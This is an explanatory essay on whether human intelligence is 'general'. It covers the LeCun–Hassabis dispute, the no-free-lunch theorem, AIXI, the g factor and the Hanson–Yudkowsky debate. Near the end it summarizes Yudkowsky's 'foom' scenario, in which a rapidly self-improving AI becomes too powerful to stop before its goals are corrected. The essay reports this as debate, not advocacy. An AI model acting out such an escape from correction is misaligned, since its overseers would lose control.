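# Is human intelligence general? The LeCun–Hassabis dispute and the meaning of "general intelligence"

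## What LeCun and Hassabis disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how wide that range is, how well the AI must perform, and whether the ability to learn counts. People who use the name this way assume that human intelligence is itself general. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks human intelligence is specialized, which makes "AGI" a misnomer. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, thinks that brains are extremely general and that LeCun has confused two different ideas. They argued about it in public in December 2025.

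### The December 2025 exchange

The dispute began when LeCun, who was leaving Meta, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialized. The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quoted the line that drew most of the attention: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He also called people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional".

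Hassabis replied on X on 22 December that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Brains, he wrote, "are in fact extremely general". He accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it is learning. He was referring to the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning or search method beats another. But for him, generality was about what a system's architecture could learn in theory, and by that measure he considered brains and today's large AI models close to a Turing machine, the idealized computer that can carry out any computation.

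LeCun replied the same day that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary". He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, LeCun granted that the brain is a universal computer in theory, but said it is highly inefficient at most computational problems and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions. Elon Musk then reposted Hassabis with the comment "Demis is right", which gave the exchange a much larger audience.

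Within a day, each man had conceded something that sounds like the other's position. Hassabis had agreed that brains specialize, and LeCun had agreed that brains can in theory compute anything. The dispute seems to be about more than a word, even though these concessions make it look like a quarrel over one. Both sides kept producing evidence, and some of it bears on a question of fact: how far human learning extends beyond what evolution prepared people to learn.

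### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, for AI that would rival or surpass the human brain and could reason with general knowledge. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel arrived at the same phrase in the early 2000s without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and theirs is the usage that spread. They wanted a contrast with narrow AI, meaning programs that do one job, such as playing chess or reading the numbers on a cheque. Most of the field had retreated to narrow work by then. In the 1990s, Goertzel recalled to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines sounded like "a nutcase". The new name marked out the people who still wanted to try. (Legg went on to found DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, so Hassabis was defending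 a term that his own co-founder had helped to put into circulation.)

General AI can be distinguished from narrow AI even if human intelligence isn't general in any deep sense, because the distinction requires only that some systems do many things and others do one. Goertzel didn't treat people as the standard of perfection either. He told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point," and Musser goes on to treat generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models, systems that learn by predicting the next word of a text, were barely articulate but could address almost any topic. On this point LeCun has a fair complaint about current usage, because people now say "general" to mean "as good as a human" and sometimes "better than any human", and a listener can't tell which.

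### LeCun's case that people are specialists

LeCun's main argument is evolutionary. People move through the physical world and deal with one another extremely well because their ancestors had to, and they mistake this fit between their brains and the surroundings that shaped them for all-round ability. He supports this with Moravec's paradox, which notes that computers could do calculus decades ago while robots still do badly at things any cat can do. Physical skill feels easy to people only because they evolved to have it.

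LeCun gave a fuller version in 2019, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, with a thought experiment he called "quasi mathematical". About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cuts the nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the fibres in a fixed random order. All the information still gets through, but signals from adjacent points in the world now arrive in distant parts of the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. LeCun predicted that the patient would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the surgeon operated in infancy.

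Nobody has tested this prediction on an infant, but LeCun has good grounds for it. He made his name with convolutional networks, image-recognition systems that have the same built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related. Such an assumption, which a learner has before it sees any data, is called a prior. This one helps enormously with photographs but is useless once the pixels are shuffled. If the visual cortex works in a similar way, human sight is good because its built-in assumptions happen to match the world.

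When Fridman said that the brain seems impressively able to adjust, LeCun answered that people feel general because "we can't imagine tasks that are outside of our comprehension", and so we judge ourselves on the ones we can. He gave the example of a box of gas. A physicist describes it with a few numbers, such as pressure, volume and temperature, but its complete state includes the position and momentum of every molecule. We call everything we don't know about that state heat, or entropy. LeCun suggested that the molecules' motion might have strong structure that people are not wired to perceive.

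This is a warning about how people grade themselves, since any list of tasks meant to test human breadth contains only tasks that a human thought of. Taken literally, the claim is close to untestable, because nobody can give an example of a task that nobody can conceive. LeCun's own examples are things people can conceive of. A reader can understand the shuffled eye in a minute, and LeCun could use heat as an illustration only because physicists worked out that it is molecular motion, even though nobody can see a molecule. A weaker claim, that people leave the tasks they are bad at off the list, can be checked and is probably true.

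### Hassabis's case that brains are general

Hassabis argues from what people have done. Brains "were evolved for hunter gathering", as he put it in his post, and they went on to produce chess, modern science and the 747. Evolution didn't select for skill at aerodynamics, but the abilities it produced for tracking animals and living in groups turned out to work on partial differential equations too. A specialist, in the ordinary sense of the word, doesn't carry its abilities over to such different problems, just as a convolutional network trained on photographs doesn't learn law.

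LeCun could reply in two ways. First, aircraft and physics still belong to the physical world, so they may be closer to hunting than they seem. I find this reply weak when applied to pure mathematics or legal codes, which have little to do with hunting. Second, building a 747 took thousands of engineers, using writing, mathematics and machine tools developed over centuries, so the breadth may belong to the civilization more than to any individual.

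The point about civilization is stronger, but brains invented the writing and the tools, and each new engineer still has to learn the trade with one brain in a few years.

Hassabis has also argued in interviews for years that the human mind is the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible. He uses the mind to show that general intelligence breaks no law of nature and to set a standard for machines, since a machine that can do everything the human mind can do has matched the one known example.

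LeCun makes a similar argument about learning. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, he explained why he had trusted neural networks when the textbooks advised against them by citing people who claimed to prove that heavier-than-air flight was impossible, even though birds fly. The brain is a large network of neurons, and it works, so he concluded that the textbooks had to be wrong somewhere. He accepts the brain as proof that human-level intelligence can exist. But the brain's existence can't show that human-level intelligence is *general*, because whether that description fits is what he and Hassabis disagree about.

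### Chess

LeCun and Hassabis both used chess as an example, but to measure different things. "Chess. We suck," LeCun said on the podcast. Playing well means searching a branching tree of moves and replies. Machines have the speed and memory for this and people don't, so machines beat people easily.

Hassabis replied that it was amazing "that humans could have invented chess in the first place". He allowed that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his generation, may not play optimally, because he has finite memory and limited time. But he was impressed that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could play at that level.

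LeCun compares human chess with the best possible play, and by that measure people play poorly. Hassabis asks how many unfamiliar things a person can learn to do, and chess is one of many. Each is right about his own question, and the two claims are compatible because a mind can learn many things without doing them especially well. The invention of chess is weaker evidence for Hassabis than it seems, because people kept the games that suited them, with a board they can take in at a glance and rules a child can learn in an afternoon. Better evidence is that people, who are bad at deep search, built machines to do it for them.

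### An old view, and what it leaves open

LeCun held this view before the podcast. "I don't like the term AGI," he said in the 2019 interview, because it implies that human intelligence is general when it is "very, very specialized". In a lecture at Columbia University he said "I hate that term", as Columbia Engineering reported, and repeated his point that people can think only of the problems they are able to imagine.

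By then he had a replacement. At a Paris conference in February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed, he explained that his group at Meta said "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI, pronounced like the French word for "friend". He listed what such a system would need:

- a model of how the world works, learned from sensory input such as video
- persistent memory
- the ability to plan actions towards an objective, and to reason
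- control and safety by design, where today's language models get them from fine-tuning (further training after the main run)

The list describes how a mind should work but not how many tasks it should cover. LeCun kept the name after leaving Meta. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. In 2026 he and several co-authors also proposed "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a goal to replace AGI, and in July he still said that "the G in AGI is nonsense".

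LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible, and he expects machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. Most people who use the term "AGI" would call such machines AGI or something beyond it, so none of this expresses doubt about how capable machines can become.

The two men also disagree about how and when AI will reach human level, but that is a separate dispute. LeCun said on the podcast that language models will not reach it. Hassabis is more hopeful about them but does not think they are enough. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he gave even odds of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's, and said that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be necessary. Someone could accept LeCun's view of human intelligence and Hassabis's timetable, or the reverse, without contradiction.

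### Three senses of "general"

Much of the confusion clears once "general" has three separate meanings.

*Universal generality* means doing well in every computable environment, meaning any world whose rules a computer program could generate. Hassabis calls this "universal intelligence", and neither man thinks people have it. LeCun argues against it with his shuffled-eye example, and Hassabis accepted in his post that finite systems must specialize. If LeCun is disputing only this kind of generality, he is disputing a claim Hassabis never defended.

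*Generality in principle* is the ability to learn any computable task given unlimited time, memory and data. Hassabis says both brains and large AI models have it, and this is the sense of "general" he spelled out in his reply. LeCun accepts that the brain has it but doesn't think it matters, because no one has unlimited time or memory.

*Practical breadth* is the ability to learn a wide range of the tasks people meet or invent, with realistic time and resources. Hassabis also claims that humans have this breadth, and his examples support that claim. People with ordinary lifespans developed science and built the 747, so these achievements are little evidence of what a brain could learn with unlimited memory.

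LeCun's position on practical breadth is less clear. He told Fridman that people are general over "all the things that we can apprehend", which comes close to affirming it. But he denies that this much breadth makes human intelligence "general", because he compares it with everything a mind might conceivably have to learn, while Hassabis compares it with what a hunter-gatherer needed. That disagreement is about vocabulary, as LeCun said. They also disagree in substance about how quickly human learning gets worse as tasks get further from the world people evolved in. LeCun expects a steep drop, and Hassabis points to a long record of people learning things that nothing in their evolution had prepared them for.

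## Can any finite mind be general?

LeCun argues mathematically that humans can learn almost none of the possible tasks. He treats each of the optic nerve's million fibres as either active or silent. A yes-or-no visual task, such as deciding whether a cat is in view, is then a rule that gives an answer for every possible pattern of active fibres. There are 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number about 301,000 digits long. Since each pattern can get either answer, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks.

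On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, LeCun said only that the visual cortex could compute a tiny fraction of these tasks. In his December 2025 reply to Hassabis, he calculated a limit for the brain, assuming that it has 10^14 synapses (the connections between neurons) and that each takes 32 bits to describe, for a total of 3.2 × 10^15 bits. A brain that can be described in that many bits can compute at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different functions. The exponent in that number has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of tasks has about 301,000.

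### Why the count proves too much

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every physical system. Storing an arbitrary table of answers for n fibres takes 2^n bits, so the brain's 3.2 × 10^15 bits are enough for any task on 51 fibres. A computer with a billion times as much memory could handle 81. If each of the about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe stored one bit, together they could handle 265. LeCun concluded on the podcast that people are "ridiculously specialized", but by this standard so is any machine we could build, including the ones he expects to surpass us.

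Nearly all the functions in the count are also useless as examples of things a mind might have learned. Most have no pattern, so the shortest way to describe one is to write out its whole table. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table itself. When a table has no pattern, the answers a learner has seen carry no information about the others, so it can only memorize. Someone who took in ten images a second for eighty years would see about 25 billion of the 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and a cleverer learner would do no better on the rest.

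LeCun seems to know this. He made a similar point to Fridman when he joked that all integers are random except those a person could manage to write out. But the point weakens his conclusion, because failing to learn a patternless table is not a human blind spot. To show that people are specialists in an interesting sense, he needs a task with a pattern that some other learner could pick up and people can't.

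### The scrambled eye and the rewired ferrets

His scrambled optic nerve is a task of that kind. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, so a computer that recorded enough of the scrambled signal could work out which fibres belong side by side and put them back in order. Writing down the complete rearrangement takes about 18.5 million bits, a little over two megabytes. If LeCun is right that even an infant's visual cortex could never adjust to the scrambling, the brain can't solve a fairly modest learning problem because of how its neurons connect.

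The closest experiments are on ferrets. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT damaged the midbrain of newborn ferrets so that the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound signals to the cortex, lost its usual input. Fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex. According to the Pallas lab, Sarah Pallas began a study of what such animals could perceive, Laurie von Melchner completed it, and *Nature* published it in 2000.

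*Rewired animals and sensory substitution* (O'Regan, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers rewired one hemisphere of each ferret's brain. They trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds, using only stimuli that the normal hemisphere would process. Then they showed the ferrets lights that only the rewired hemisphere could pick up. The ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to lights, although the signals were going through cortex that normally handles sound.

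Lesion experiments supported the interpretation. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that destroying the ordinary visual relay made no significant difference to the ferrets' performance, while destroying the rewired auditory cortex left them largely unable to detect the lights but still able to detect sounds. The rewired animals could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than animals using a normal visual pathway.

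The auditory cortex had changed physically too. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, imaged it in four rewired ferrets and found cells that responded to lines at particular angles. The cells were about as selective as those in normal visual cortex and formed a similar map, in which preferred angles rotate around central points like the blades of a pinwheel. The map was less orderly, however, with about a quarter as many pinwheels per square millimetre.

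This supports Hassabis, because that patch of cortex had evolved to process sound but learned to process light well enough to guide behaviour. A brain made of fixed, single-purpose parts could not do this. The natural explanation is that different areas of cortex learn in much the same way and adapt to whatever input they receive.

Researchers disagree about how far this flexibility extends. Makin and Krakauer point out that the lesion tests measured only whether a ferret could detect a light, which doesn't require the elaborate map of angles. They think the auditory cortex applied an existing general operation to a new input. Visual and auditory cortex have similar basic circuits, and nobody knows whether the surgery would have worked if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which lacks those circuits. Makin and Krakauer also note that babies who have strokes around birth often recover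 poorly, which is hard to explain if young cortex can perform any function.

Pallas (2017), in *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, reports that the rewiring also made the auditory cortex worse at hearing. Its cells needed louder sounds to respond and distinguished pitches less finely, and its orderly map of pitch had almost vanished. Pallas suggests that the two-dimensional map of visual space interfered with the one-dimensional map of sound frequency.

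That map of visual space also explains why the ferrets don't refute LeCun. The surgery sent visual input to an unusual place but kept its layout, so neighbouring points in the scene still arrived at neighbouring points in the cortex. Ellsworth (2004), in *Intrinsic Constraints on Cross-modal Plasticity*, studied mice that had a similar operation and found part of the reason the layout is kept. The auditory thalamus has a chemical gradient much like the one in the visual thalamus, and the incoming fibres use it to connect in order. In mice without the relevant molecules, the connections spread more widely.

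The surgeon in LeCun's thought experiment destroys this spatial order. So the ferret experiments are evidence that cortex can learn from an unfamiliar source, but they don't show whether it could learn from an input that has lost its spatial layout. LeCun's prediction about that second case is still plausible.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem is a more careful version of the point about patternless tables. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a form of it for search. Averaged over all possible problems, any two search methods that never try the same point twice perform equally well. Wolpert had already proved a form for learning, which concerns accuracy on inputs the learner hasn't seen. Averaged over every possible target function, every learner does exactly as well as a coin toss on yes-or-no questions about those inputs.

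Three-bit inputs are few enough to check this by hand. There are eight of them, from 000 to 111, and each can have the output 0 or 1, which gives 2^8 = 256 possible functions. Suppose a learner has seen the correct outputs for five inputs. Eight of the 256 functions agree with what it has seen, one for each way of filling in the three missing outputs. Whatever the learner guesses for those three, it will get all of them right for one of the eight functions, two right for three functions, one right for another three, and none right for the last, for an average of 1.5 out of three.

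Now suppose that the learner knows something in advance. The target has to be a constant, a copy of one of the three input bits, or the reverse of one of them, so there are only eight candidates. The learner sees these examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 |

Only "copy the first bit" fits, so the missing outputs must be 0 for 011 and 1 for both 101 and 110, and all three guesses are right. Two of the examples would have been enough, because 000 → 0 rules out the constant 1 and all three reversed bits, and 100 → 1 rules out everything left but "copy the first bit".

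The learner's gain came entirely from its prior. If the function had matched the five examples but broken the rule on the other three inputs, the same learner would have got all three wrong. Over all 256 functions, these gains and losses cancel exactly.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), LeCun and his co-authors argue that the theorem makes any definition of AGI that claims true generality infeasible. They add that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, none left for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share. But one rule gave the three-bit learner three answers, and LeCun and his co-authors accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. They also warn, correctly, that unrelated tasks can interfere with one another,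 as sight and hearing seem to have done in the ferrets.

The theorem rules out universal generality if every conceivable function counts equally, as Hassabis accepted. It still allows practical breadth, because the problems people meet are not a random draw from all possible functions. Objects persist from one moment to the next, nearby things affect each other more than distant ones, and the same few physical laws hold in kitchens and in jet engines. A prior that fits these regularities can help with an enormous variety of tasks. Finding out how many tasks the human prior helps with requires studying people and the world, because an average over all functions doesn't measure that.

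### Scoring an agent on every computable world

There is a way to define intelligence across all computable worlds without running into the theorem. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published it in 2007, under the name "universal intelligence", which is the phrase Hassabis later used against LeCun. They imagine an agent that takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return, with total reward never more than 1. The agent's score is a sum over every computable environment μ:

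score = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × (the agent's expected total reward in μ)

K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a chosen universal computer. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

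The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure because the measure gives simple worlds more weight, which in effect builds a preference for simplicity into the test. If all functions counted equally, every continuation that fits the past would be equally likely, and an agent could learn nothing from experience about what comes next. With the unequal weights, the simplest explanations of what an agent has seen carry most of the weight, so an agent that bets on them will do better on average.

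Hutter had also defined an agent, AIXI, that makes these bets as well as possible. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, weights each one by its length in the same way, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. It has no special skills, but it would learn chess, or the scrambled eye, by finding the short programs that explain what it observes.

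Nobody can build AIXI or compute the score exactly. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for some environment, you have to rule out every shorter one, and some of those may run forever without producing a result. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop. AIXI has the same problem at every step, because it has to weigh all programs.

In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself raised a different problem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Switching computers changes K by no more than a fixed amount, which is harmless for many theoretical purposes. But the weights here depend exponentially on K, so the change can reverse their order. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI behaves terribly with an unlucky or malicious choice of reference computer, and that the ranking of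 agents by intelligence is "entirely subjective".

On an ordinary computer, a program that simulates the scrambled eye's world needs the extra 18.5 million bits to specify the rearrangement. On a computer with that rearrangement built in as a basic instruction, scrambled scenes are simple and normal ones are complicated, so an agent with human eyes would look like the odd specialist. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore still depends on a prior. They moved it from the learner to the scoring rule, but someone still has to choose it.

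Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition because no finite agent could do well in all computable environments. This is slightly unfair, since the formula ranks agents and doesn't require any of them to succeed everywhere. But nobody in this dispute thinks people would rank near the top. As the paper notes, Legg and Hutter chose the word "universal" because they thought human intelligence "far too limited" a standard.

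### Does Turing completeness make a brain general?

In the post that The Decoder quoted, Hassabis based his claim on generality in principle, an idea that draws on Turing completeness. A system is Turing complete if, with unlimited memory, it can run every program that any computer can run.

LeCun grants that a trained person with an unlimited supply of pens and paper is Turing complete. The person only has to look up a rule, write or erase a symbol, move to another place on the page and repeat. But Turing completeness is the ability to *run* any program, and someone has to supply the program. A clerk could work through a chess engine's arithmetic by hand and play excellent moves, very slowly, without learning anything about chess.

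Very simple systems can also be Turing complete. One of the 256 three-bit functions from the earlier example is enough. The function, known as Rule 110, outputs 0 for 000, 100 and 111 and 1 for everything else. It is applied to a long row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and sets each cell's next value from the current values of that cell and its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that a row updated this way can carry out any computation. If Turing completeness made a system general, Rule 110 would be as general as a person, yet nobody would call a row of cells intelligent.

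Hassabis could reply that he wrote about learning, and that a Turing-complete system can run a learning program too. For instance, it could try every possible program in order of length until one fits the data. But no computable learner can learn everything computable, and that includes brains if brains are computable. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of its prediction. The second program's output is a computable sequence, and the predictor gets every bit of it wrong, however much of the sequence it is given. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made an argument of this kind in 1963.

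The exception is artificial, because the sequence is built only to defeat one particular predictor, and a different predictor could learn it. If the target program's length and running time are limited, trying every program works in principle but takes too long in practice. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. Testing a billion of them each second would take 40 trillion years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe.

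Goldfeder and colleagues give Hassabis a similar answer. They deny that they have confused general with universal intelligence, and say that people have neither. They write that it is "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing complete. LeCun had conceded more in December, but he had allowed the brain an endless supply of paper. Even if brains are approximately Turing complete, they argue, finite memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

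They are right that the claim is nearly irrelevant to real minds because it assumes unlimited resources. What people can learn in a lifetime depends on how good their priors are, which Turing completeness doesn't affect. But "a tiny sliver of possible problems" repeats the counting argument, and it would be just as true of a mind that could learn every science on Earth in a week.

The paper is more generous about what people actually do, describing humans as "capable of accomplishing or quickly learning a wide range of incredible things", which amounts to practical breadth. It limits this ability to the range of tasks people evolved to deal with, and mentions echolocation as something that other animals do and people can't do at a high level. Yet Makin and Krakauer note that some blind people find their way around obstacles by listening for echoes. They do this much less well than bats, but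 they have learned to use a sense that evolved in other species.

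## Is human ability one general faculty or many specific ones?

Psychologists have their own meaning for "general intelligence", and it is much older than the argument about AI. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be quick at arithmetic and good at picturing how a shape looks from behind. Psychologists call the common statistical factor behind these correlations the g factor, or g.

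### How to extract g

Suppose a psychologist gives ten tests to a large group of people, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.3. She rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 10. Then she uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the ten scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The weights are equal because every pair of tests has the same correlation.

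A plain sum of the ten scores has a variance of 37: 10 from the tests themselves, plus 0.3 for each of the 90 ways to pair one test with a different one. Weights that obey the rule shrink this by a factor of ten, to 3.7. So the first component has 37% of the total variance:

(1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.37

If the tests had not correlated at all, the first component would have accounted for 10% of the variance, the same as each of the other nine. Because the tests do correlate, the other nine account for 7% each.

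*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in batteries of human tests. Batteries built independently by different psychologists also give nearly the same g, with correlations above 0.95. A person's g predicts education, job performance and health. However, the percentage of variance depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.3, the first component accounts for 44% of the variance with five tests and 31% with a hundred.

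### Three ways to get the same correlations

Spearman thought g was a real quantity in the mind, a kind of mental energy that people have in different amounts. This would explain the example, because if each score is 0.55 times a person's energy plus something specific to that test, any two tests correlate at 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.3.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require any such quantity. If the mind has a thousand small, independent processes and each test draws on 300 of them at random, two tests will share about 90 of their 300 processes, which again gives a correlation of 0.3. Thomson's model attracted little attention at the time because people found it hard to understand, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*.

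Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006). In their model, abilities help one another grow during childhood. A child with a larger vocabulary reads more easily, for example, and reading then adds to the vocabulary. Each ability has its own limit, set by genes and surroundings, and help from the other abilities raises it above that limit. Once growth stops, the model gives:

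final level of an ability = its own limit + Σ (strength of help × final level of each other ability)

If ten abilities have unrelated limits, and each ability raises every other by 6% of its own final level, the adult abilities will correlate at 0.3 even though they had nothing in common at the start.

The first component explains 37% of the variance in all three models, so we can't use its size to decide which model is right. Krakauer separates *psychometric* g, the statistical pattern, from *psychological* g, a single capacity that causes the pattern. Hardly anyone disputes that the pattern exists, but Thomson's model and mutualism both reproduce it without such a capacity.

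Other evidence hasn't settled the choice. In a later review, *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas and colleagues write that a century of research has produced no agreement on where g comes from or how it works in the brain. They also report two objections to Thomson's explanation. Some very narrow tests are good measures of g, which is odd if a test measures g by drawing on many processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem like nearly the same task, yet the scores often correlate only modestly. They allow that all three explanations may be partly true.

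### What g cannot show

What psychologists measure as "general intelligence," or g, describes differences between people, so its existence does not by itself support Hassabis's claim that human intelligence is general. Almost every child learns to speak, but a test that everyone passes has no variance, so it adds nothing to g, however remarkable the ability is. If everyone had the same mental abilities, there would be no g, but people could still learn everything they learn now.

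A g factor within a species also doesn't show that the species has general intelligence. Krakauer mentions evidence of a g factor in mice. If that evidence is right, some mice are better than others across a range of tasks, perhaps because they are healthier or have faster neurons, but mice as a species are still nowhere near building a 747. Nor does g support LeCun's view that human intelligence is specialized. Even if Thomson was right that g reflects a thousand small processes, those processes might together cover an enormous range of tasks.

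Researchers have run the same kind of analysis on AI models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 96 model configurations' scores on twelve benchmarks and found that one component accounted for 79% of the variance, though several factors predicted a held-out benchmark slightly better than one did. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models text versions of thirteen human tests and found two shared dimensions. These results describe differences between models, so they can't show how general any one model is.

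### Hanson's many tools

We can learn more about why humans as a species are so capable by comparing them with other animals and asking how much of their ability comes from culture. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have been arguing about this since 2008. The institute collected their early exchanges in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. They disagree about whether that is likely, partly because they disagree about what intelligence consists of.

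Hanson thinks human ability is a large stock of specific tools and knowledge, much of it cultural. In a 2011 post, *The Betterness Explosion*, he imagined people who are tired of improving things one at a time and hope for a grand theory of "betterness" that would improve everything at once. He argued that we would laugh at them, because "better" summarizes many separate qualities. Hanson considers "intelligence" a similar summary, an average over many mental tasks that is raised by getting better at a lot of them.

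He draws the same conclusion from his experience of software and business. Programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and they spend most of their effort managing the complexity. Large innovations are rare, and most of the value comes from many small ones.

If Hanson is right, AI should improve through many small gains by firms that buy, copy and build on one another's work. He accepts that the whole economy might grow much faster than today, but on his view no small team would leave everyone else behind by finding one missing idea. Any danger would build up across many systems, with time to notice and correct problems.

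### Yudkowsky's bees, beavers and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky thinks people evolved an ability that works across domains. Bees evolved to build hives and beavers to build dams, but neither can learn to build what the other builds. A person can watch both, understand what each structure is for, and build a dam with a honeycomb inside to make it stronger.

He thinks this ability came from fairly small changes. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, which is a short time in evolution. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts, yet only humans have been to the Moon. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued from this record that improvements to the brain did not have steeply diminishing returns along the way, since getting from something like a chimpanzee to us took neither vastly larger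 brains nor vastly more time.

An AI that gained a similar advantage would get better at many things at once, perhaps including designing AI. Each improvement could then make the next one easier to find. Yudkowsky concluded that the first system to reach this point might become too powerful to stop before anyone corrected its goals, so its builders would have to get those goals right in advance.

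As Yudkowsky (2017) recalled in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Hanson explained the human advantage over chimpanzees as a one-time gain from being able to accumulate culture. In this account, a chimpanzee's discoveries mostly die with it. Once our ancestors could pass on what they learned, knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations, and it accounts for most of what looks like superior brainpower.

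Yudkowsky replied that people need the right kind of brain to learn from one another. He has a point, because chimpanzees raised in human homes learned very little human culture. But Hanson can accept that a small change in the brain had enormous effects and still argue that it worked by making culture possible, which can't happen twice. An AI trained on human writing already has that culture, so a modest improvement in its design might not bring another leap on that scale.

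### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the two men argued about AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned from games by human experts and used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network and learned only by playing itself. It reached a superhuman level in three days and became the strongest version yet.

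Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson's view of accumulated knowledge. People had spent centuries working out opening patterns and tactics and teaching them to children. DeepMind discarded all of this knowledge, and the program got better. DeepMind also didn't need an economy of suppliers making specialized Go components. It simplified the design, and within about two years Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human player.

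Hanson welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another simple, general tool that does superhuman work, but he saw no reason to think it was nearly the last one needed for general AI. Computer scientists had long had such tools for many problems, including methods for sorting lists and for fitting lines to data, and all of them together hadn't come close to a general AI. He thought AI progress had been slow when averaged over all the work in the economy, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

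Go was a poor test of the disagreement. The rules are exact, and a computer can easily play millions of games against itself, so it can generate all the experience it needs. Medicine and politics are different because a learner has to find out facts about the world. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero "clearly isn't a general AI". He expected Hanson's side to respond that such facts are hard to learn, but he doubted that this would slow a machine that could do centuries of human-style learning in three days.

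Large language models have been a better test, and they support Yudkowsky's view on the importance of a simple design. One kind of network, trained mainly to predict text, can write programs, discuss contracts and prove theorems. Yudkowsky later wrote that systems had begun to generalize with even simpler designs than he had argued for against Hanson. Hanson's estimate of "centuries" now looks far too long. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI proof that solutions to one version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a finite time. It also cites a system that helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

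The way these models improved fits Hanson's view better. Over the past decade, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year, and Genewein and colleagues attribute this largely to many small changes that add up. The models also got much of their breadth from text that people wrote, the cultural stock Hanson described. No laboratory has yet gained a large lead over the others.

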